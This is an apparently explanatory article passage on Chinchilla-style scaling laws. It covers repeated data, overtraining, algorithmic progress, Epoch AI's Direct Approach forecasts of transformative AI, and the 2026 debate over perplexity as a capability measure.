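The constant R\* determines how quickly repeated data loses value, and its fitted value is about 15. When R is small, D′ is close to the total number of tokens processed, so a repeated token is worth nearly as much as a new one. With R\* at 15, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 are worth 10.5, and 40 are worth 14.9. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the effective data can never exceed U(1 + R\*), however long training continues. Here that limit is 16 times the unique text.

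A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a validation loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. Under the square-root rule, stretching the text 3.7-fold through repetition supports about 14 times as much compute, or nearly two years of growth at the recent rate. Adding those two years to Epoch's dates would count repetition twice, because the 300 trillion tokens already include an allowance for it.

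Muennighoff and colleagues discounted model size in the same way, so that each parameter beyond the optimal number for the unique text counted for less than the one before. In their fit, surplus parameters lost value faster than repeated tokens did, so a developer short of text would do better to use most extra compute for more epochs. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The model sized by their law had 27 percent fewer parameters than the one sized by Chinchilla's rule, and it reached a lower loss.

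This law becomes inaccurate when data is repeated many times, because D′ can level off but never fall, whereas real models eventually get worse as they memorise their training text. At 44 epochs, some models' losses rose midway through training, and the law's predicted losses were far too low. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) could prevent this.

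In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the additive formula has the wrong form when data repeat, because the value of more text then depends on the size of the model. Videau and colleagues measured the same weakness in *Skaling*. The alternative formula from Xu and colleagues includes this dependence, and it fitted their experiments substantially better. They also estimated that hiding random parts of the input during training helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

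*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses the formula for D′ to compare ordinary language models with diffusion models, which learn to restore masked text instead of always predicting the next token. It finds that the diffusion models gain more from repeated data. This might matter because, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes, the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies training mixes in which only one ingredient is unlimited and the others are severely limited. R\* therefore seems to depend on the training recipe, and a forecaster who fixes it at 15 will probably understate how much training a fixed stock of data can support.

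### Smaller models trained for longer

The compute-optimal split minimises the cost of training and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Inference, as running a trained model is called, takes about 2N FLOP per token. A developer who expects to process I tokens will therefore spend 6ND + 2NI in total. Nikhil Sardana and Jonathan Frankle (2023), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, used the Chinchilla formula to find the cheapest combination of N and D for a chosen loss once that second term is included. The balance condition for training alone then gains a factor:

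$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}\left(1 + \frac{I}{3D}\right)$$

The more inference a developer expects a model to perform, the smaller the model should be and the more text it should be trained on. Sardana and Frankle concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than Chinchilla recommends. A later version of their paper reports 47 training runs, in which models kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

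With the refitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla (35 billion parameters) reaches the same loss when trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 30 percent more training compute. The smaller model needs half as much compute to process each token, so it saves enough to offset the extra training after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, the smaller model needs only 2.6 trillion training tokens and takes 8 percent less compute to train than Chinchilla, so there is no trade-off at this size. Using DeepMind's constants for this calculation therefore overstates the case for small models.

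Training for longer can make up for a smaller model only up to a point, because it does not reduce the formula's size term. Under the refitted formula, no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss on the same kind of text, however long it trained.

Within that limit, overtraining (using more tokens per parameter than is optimal for training) requires fairly little extra compute. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had 214 tokens per parameter. By the refitted formula, it used about 1.7 times the compute that an optimally proportioned model would have needed for the same loss. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On AI Scaling* gives a similar rule of thumb, that tenfold overtraining doubles the compute needed.

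*Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, includes overtraining, pruning a trained model and sampling many answers to the same question among the ways to use more compute in training and less in inference, or the reverse. Commercial success increases the demand for text, which complicates forecasting. An appendix to the 2024 revision of *Will we run out of data?* models a developer that maximises profit. The best policy ranges from almost no overtraining to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. Epoch estimated that fivefold overtraining would bring the exhaustion of available text forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining to 2025. In September 2025 Epoch still described exhaustion as lying ahead, so developers had probably not overtrained a hundredfold.

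### Progress in algorithms

The formula's constants describe one way of building and training models, as of 2022. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, allowed for improvement by adding a time trend. They collected published results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted augmented versions of the scaling law. In simplified form, with t for the number of years since a reference date,

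$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{gt})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{ht})^{\beta}}$$

Here g and h are the rates at which better methods increase the effective number of parameters and tokens. A later model with the same N and D therefore performs like a larger model trained on more data. From these rates, Ho and colleagues calculated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over the period than better algorithms did.

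Their interval for the halving time is wide, from about 2 to 22 months, so a year of progress could be worth anything from a 1.5-fold to a 64-fold increase in compute. The benchmark data are noisy, and the trend includes the effects of anything N and D leave out, such as cleaner training text. The trend also doesn't easily distinguish methods that reduce the text needed from methods that reduce the arithmetic needed. Villalobos and colleagues say they do not know how much of the gain comes from using less data. That share determines whether better algorithms will postpone the data bottleneck or just let developers reach it with less money.

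### The price of a lower loss

Halving the reducible loss takes about 88 times more compute with the unrounded constants and about 49 times more with the refitted ones. If compute grows fourfold each year, reaching those levels takes 3.2 and 2.8 years, respectively. If better algorithms also cut the compute required to a third each year, a rate in line with Epoch's estimates, the times fall to 1.8 and 1.6 years.

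The philosopher Toby Ord says in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that halving a model's loss takes a million times more compute, which shows "extreme diminishing returns". His figure comes from the 2020 scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, in which the whole loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so halving it requires doubling compute 20 times. That law has no irreducible loss term, so Ord's million and the 49 above refer to different quantities.

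Kaplan's law and Chinchilla's give very different compute estimates even for the same change in loss. In Ord's example, cutting loss from 6 nats to 3 takes a million times more compute under Kaplan's law but about 1,200 times more under the refitted Chinchilla formula, because most of the loss at that stage is reducible. Cutting it further to 1.5 would take another factor of a million under Kaplan's law, but is impossible under Chinchilla's because 1.5 is below E, the irreducible loss. The comparison is rough, since the two laws were fitted to different text.

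Ord concludes that the Chinchilla paper makes matters worse, because its curve of loss against compute bends on logarithmic axes, which means returns diminish faster than under a power law. The constant E in the formula sets a floor on the loss, and a floor produces exactly that bend. If the formula is right, subtracting E leaves a straight line. Whether to subtract it depends on whether one cares about the total loss or about how much of the avoidable loss is left, a distinction Ord's essay doesn't discuss.

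Ord's broader point holds under this law too. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute, and halving it again takes another factor of 49. In a discussion thread on the EA Forum in February 2026, Ord again described the gains as steady but dependent on exponentially growing inputs. In the essay, Ord also notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times more compute than the model before. Under the formula, that is enough to roughly halve the reducible loss each time, if model size and training data were well balanced. Users saw a large improvement with each generation, and Ord accepts that a model's practical value may grow much faster than its technical scores.

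## Forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

To predict a date from falling losses, a forecaster has to decide how low the loss must go before AI changes the economy. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) proposed an imitation-based threshold for transformative AI, meaning AI whose wide use would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. They reasoned that if a trained judge cannot tell a model's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the model must be at least as good at science as those scientists. The Chinchilla formula then gives the compute needed to train such a model. Epoch AI, where Barnett and Besiroglu both worked, named this method the Direct Approach.

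### From loss to an imitation test

Write p for the distribution of human text and q for the distribution that a model has learned. The model's cross-entropy loss on human text splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of human text. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over human text and is zero only when q equals p. If E in the Chinchilla formula equals H(p), the reducible loss, L − E, is the KL divergence per token.

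An ideal judge, who knows both the human and model distributions, can use every token as evidence of who wrote a text. Suppose a human would choose the next word with a probability of 2 percent and the model with a probability of 1 percent. Seeing that word doubles the odds that a human wrote the text, which adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of the odds. Some words lower the odds, but over a long human text the log odds rise by an average of L − E per token.

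A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 percent confidence needs odds of nine to one, or log odds of 2.20. One time in ten the judge stops at the wrong answer, so the average log odds in favour of the right one are 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. By a theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald, this average equals the expected number of tokens read multiplied by the average gain per token. The expected number of tokens is therefore

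$$K \approx \frac{1.76\,s}{L - E}$$

where s is 1 for an ideal judge. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu give them a larger s, the slowdown factor. They call K the model's k-performance. With the refitted constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.157 nats, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens to identify it, and a judge who is 53 times slower would need about 590.

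The derivation makes two simplifications. Because words in a text depend on one another, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and can all be estimated from one long enough sample. They also use L − E, which measures the evidence per token in human text, for text the model writes. The evidence per token in that text is the reverse divergence, with p and q swapped. Liu (2024) states explicitly in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that the two are interchangeable only when the model is already close to human.

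### The compute for one convincing paper

Epoch AI estimates that the average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and its median guess for the slowdown factor is 53. To keep such a judge unsure for the length of a paper, a model needs a reducible loss of 1.76 × 53 / 5,600, or about 0.017 nats, roughly a ninth of Chinchilla's. The requirements below come from solving the Chinchilla formula for the model that reaches this loss with the least training compute. The calculation is not Epoch's own.

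| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 87 trillion | 22,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Refitted | 46 trillion | 620 trillion | 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The refit cuts the compute by a factor of about 70. Even the lower figure is more than 50 million times the compute of the largest run in DeepMind's fit. Training at that scale would also require about twice the 300 trillion tokens that Epoch estimates as the effective stock of public text. Under the unrounded constants, the requirement is more than 70 times that stock. The Direct Approach has no data limit, so it implicitly assumes that developers will find or make the missing text.

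One paper is also shorter than Epoch's median for the necessary k-performance, which is about 21,000 tokens, or nearly four papers. Epoch's default range comes from a poll of its staff and runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. At the median, the same calculation gives 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the unrounded constants and 3 × 10³² FLOP with the refitted ones.

Barnett and Besiroglu regard these figures as a soft upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI. Developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than imitating scientists this closely, but if the assumptions hold, they should not need more.

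### From compute to dates

Epoch AI's interactive model, first released in 2023, compares the compute required for transformative AI with the compute that developers will probably have. It runs many simulations, each with randomly drawn values for the uncertain inputs, and treats transformative AI as achieved in the first year when the available compute exceeds the requirement.

To project the supply of compute, Epoch assumes that the largest training run costs $61 million in 2023 and that spending grows until it reaches a cap of roughly 0.01 to 1.5 percent of world output. Chips improve along their historical trend, with an extra gain from specialised designs. Better algorithms multiply the effective amount of compute. For their rate of improvement, Epoch took a baseline of about 2.5-fold a year from computer vision and adjusted it for language models using an internal poll.

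Epoch first shifts probability towards higher compute requirements, because runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Then, because the method yields an upper bound, it multiplies each requirement's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP by five sevenths on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰. The fraction is a judgement, and a generous one at the top of the range, where it lowers the requirement by several orders of magnitude.

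The latest version gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85 percent by 2050 and 91 percent by 2100. The median year is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch says these numbers illustrate what follows if trends continue and do not represent its staff's overall views.

Epoch's published inputs are not entirely consistent. It says spending grows 146 to 246 percent a year, well above the 26 to 151 percent it reports for 2015 to 2022, while the appendix gives an average of about 63 percent. Perhaps the higher figures are yearly multiples, so that spending grows to between 1.46 and 2.46 times its previous level, which would fit the history better.

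A smaller discrepancy is that Epoch's description gives the constant A as 306 instead of 406.4. This is probably a misprint. *Now THIS is forecasting*, a 2024 post by the research group Convergence Analysis, which reran Epoch's notebook, lists the value as 406, with the same standard deviation of 25. If the simulations did use 306, this lowered the compute needed for any given loss by a factor of about 2.3, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

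Epoch's treatment of uncertainty in the constants is a bigger problem. It describes a separate normal distribution for each constant, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for β. With B held at 411, raising β by 0.05 reduces the data term at 100 billion tokens from 0.34 nats to 0.10, and lowering β by the same amount increases it to 1.21. DeepMind's runs rule out both values. In a fit to those runs, a change in β would come with a compensating change in B. Some of the simulated scaling laws therefore contradict the data behind the formula, and the spread of dates is partly an artefact of varying the constants independently.

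### What moves the median

An earlier version of the model had a median of 2036. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced some of its inputs with forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. The tournament had 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests.

| Input or output | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
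|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Annual gain from algorithms | 1.6–4.5-fold | 1.2–1.6-fold | 1.4–1.7-fold |
| Largest run's cost | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending made the largest difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress, and neither involves the scaling law's constants. The superforecasters' figures look too low in hindsight. Their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, well below Epoch's estimate for 2023. In October 2023 Epoch raised its own ranges for both growth rates, which helps explain the move from 2036 to 2029.

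With the superforecasters' inputs, the model produced a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75 percent, using a definition based on economic growth of more than 15 percent in a year. Most of their disagreement with Epoch therefore did not come from the inputs that Hadshar could replace.

Convergence Analysis tested the parts specific to the Direct Approach, starting from a version with a median forecast of 2033. Requiring ten times as much convincing text moved the median to 2057. Narrowing the slowdown factor's range from about 7–433 to 5–100 moved the median to 2039, and a range of 2–5 moved it to 2076. A lower slowdown factor means sharper judges, which delays the forecast because a model must imitate people more closely to fool them.

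The group also replaced DeepMind's constants with the refitted ones in a copy of Epoch's notebook, whose assumptions differ from those of the interactive model.

| Notebook output | DeepMind's constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute required | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Probability by 2030 | 10% | 19% |
| Probability by 2050 | 43% | 62% |
| Median year | 2054 | 2044 |

The correction brings the forecast forward by ten years, or by more if the fit includes the five outlier runs. Epoch indicated that it would update the interactive model, but the published description still uses DeepMind's α and β, so the 2029 median is based on the faulty fit. Correcting it would probably move that median by much less than ten years, because 2029 is already close.

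### Whether E marks human-level text

The Direct Approach uses only the difference between a model's loss and E, so it depends on E being the entropy of human text. But DeepMind fitted E to one family of transformers, trained in one way on one collection of text, and the loss of another architecture might level off at a different value. The usual defence is that the loss of a flexible enough model should converge to the entropy given unlimited data. But real transformers cannot use text outside their limited context window, so their loss may level off somewhat higher.

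Even a small gap between E and the true entropy would matter, because the target is so small. If E is 0.01 nats above the true entropy, the model in the one-paper case has to get within 0.007 nats of E instead of 0.017, which takes about 170 times as much compute under the refitted formula. If the gap is larger than 0.017 nats, no amount of compute is enough to reach the target. The standard error of the refitted E is 0.03 nats, and the refit changed E by 0.12 nats.

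Independent estimates of entropy are far too rough to settle this. Liu converted the published E of 1.69 nats per token into about 0.54 bits per character, whereas estimates from guessing games and text compression cluster around 0.8. The difference equals about 0.8 nats per token, nearly fifty times the margin in the one-paper case. Most of the other estimates are upper bounds, and the conversion depends on how the tokenizer divides the text, so the difference doesn't refute the published E.

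Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who reviewed the report for Epoch, raised a related worry about overfitting in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). Sempere counted four free constants in the scaling law, plus E and the choice of the formula's shape, and expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the law continues to hold. Sempere still called the approach elegant and recommended publication, provided the result is understood as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

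The formula describes the loss on DeepMind's general mixture of text, but scientific papers have a different entropy and possibly different exponents. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) explains that scaling laws apply only to the distribution of text used for training.

The same paper partly addresses this problem with a shifted power law that relates the loss on one dataset to the loss on another. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge the problem and present their numbers as illustrations of a method that better data could improve.

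### The judge nobody has measured

The slowdown factor also came from a poll of Epoch's staff, who put it between about 10 and 290 with 70 percent confidence. Epoch calls the factor perhaps the most subjective input. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop when they are 90 percent sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and calibration. Comparing their stopping points with an ideal judge's would give the factor. Liu objected that nobody can calculate the exact probability of a human text, and suggested having volunteers distinguish between two language models, whose probabilities are known.

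Liu also made a rough estimate from *Human or Not?*, an online game of two-minute chats in which players guessed correctly 60 to 70 percent of the time. Players gained about 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. Using the Chinchilla formula, Liu estimated that an ideal judge would gain 0.14 nats per token from GPT-4, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14. The refitted constants lower the ideal judge's gain to 0.08 nats per token and the slowdown to about 3 to 8. This is weak evidence, because the game used several models and the players could ask questions. But even with the refitted constants, a slowdown of 10 instead of 53 would raise the compute in the one-paper case more than ten-thousandfold.

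Liu calculated that, with a slowdown of 10, a scaled-up GPT able to write a convincing paper would cost about 200 years of world output, and concluded that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. The refitted constants reduce that cost to about one year of world output, with Liu's other assumptions unchanged. Neither figure accounts for cheaper chips or better algorithms.

Sempere doubted that a single factor can describe human judges. Judges who knew they were slow could correct for it, and people sometimes read evidence backwards instead of underweighting it. Sempere also pointed out that a model might be nearly perfect except for rare, obvious mistakes. One such mistake could ruin a paper, but if it multiplies the odds by 1,000 and occurs once in 10,000 tokens, it adds only 0.0007 nats to the average loss.

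### Imitation and competence

A program can play Go superbly in a style no human would use, so competence doesn't require imitating humans. Barnett and Besiroglu accept this, so they claim only an upper bound on the compute required. The bound may be very loose, since a model can waste a great deal of compute learning spelling habits and turns of phrase just to make its text indistinguishable from a human's.

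The opposite objection is more damaging because it could invalidate the bound. Scientists run experiments, but a paper records only the result. A model could learn to write convincing papers without being able to discover anything new, and Sempere wondered whether the ergodic assumption fails for texts that contain new discoveries. The reply is that a model cannot fool an expert for long without reasoning well. That is plausible for mathematics, where the argument is on the page, but less so for laboratory science, where the expert would have to repeat the experiment to discover that the data were invented.

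### Whether loss still tracks capability

A forecaster could relate loss to measured performance instead of using the imitation test, but even then, predicting the loss may be unnecessary. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple found that, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law relates training compute to the logarithm of benchmark accuracy. Predicting accuracy directly from compute extrapolated better than predicting the loss first and then the accuracy, because errors in the two steps compound.

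In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers should use perplexity, the exponential of the loss, to compare models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures the loss on private code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

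As in the Direct Approach, Pachocki picks a loss at which something important should happen, but he bases this threshold on what earlier models could do. All these losses are far below Chinchilla's E, presumably because code is more predictable than web text, so the published formula cannot produce them.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for laboratories to agree on limits on AI capability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jared Kaplan, who was lead author on the 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later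 stage that rewards a model for good results. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could shift the measured loss by changing the training mix or the format of the test, and that a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

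Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that among openly released reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Loss therefore still accounts for a good deal of progress, but a forecast based on loss alone would miss much of the rest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

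Some newer forecasts use the formula for a narrower purpose. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) predict the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a task takes a person. They use the Chinchilla formula only to convert each model's training into the compute that an optimally balanced model would need for the same loss. This made the relation between compute and task length closer to linear on logarithmic scales, raising the share of variance explained from 0.906 to 0.949 in two model families. With OpenAI's projected compute, they expect AI to manage month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than the simple trend implies. They assume AI does not speed up its own development by automating research.

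The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its November 2026 timelines update mainly on that possibility. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one leading laboratory. Its forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.
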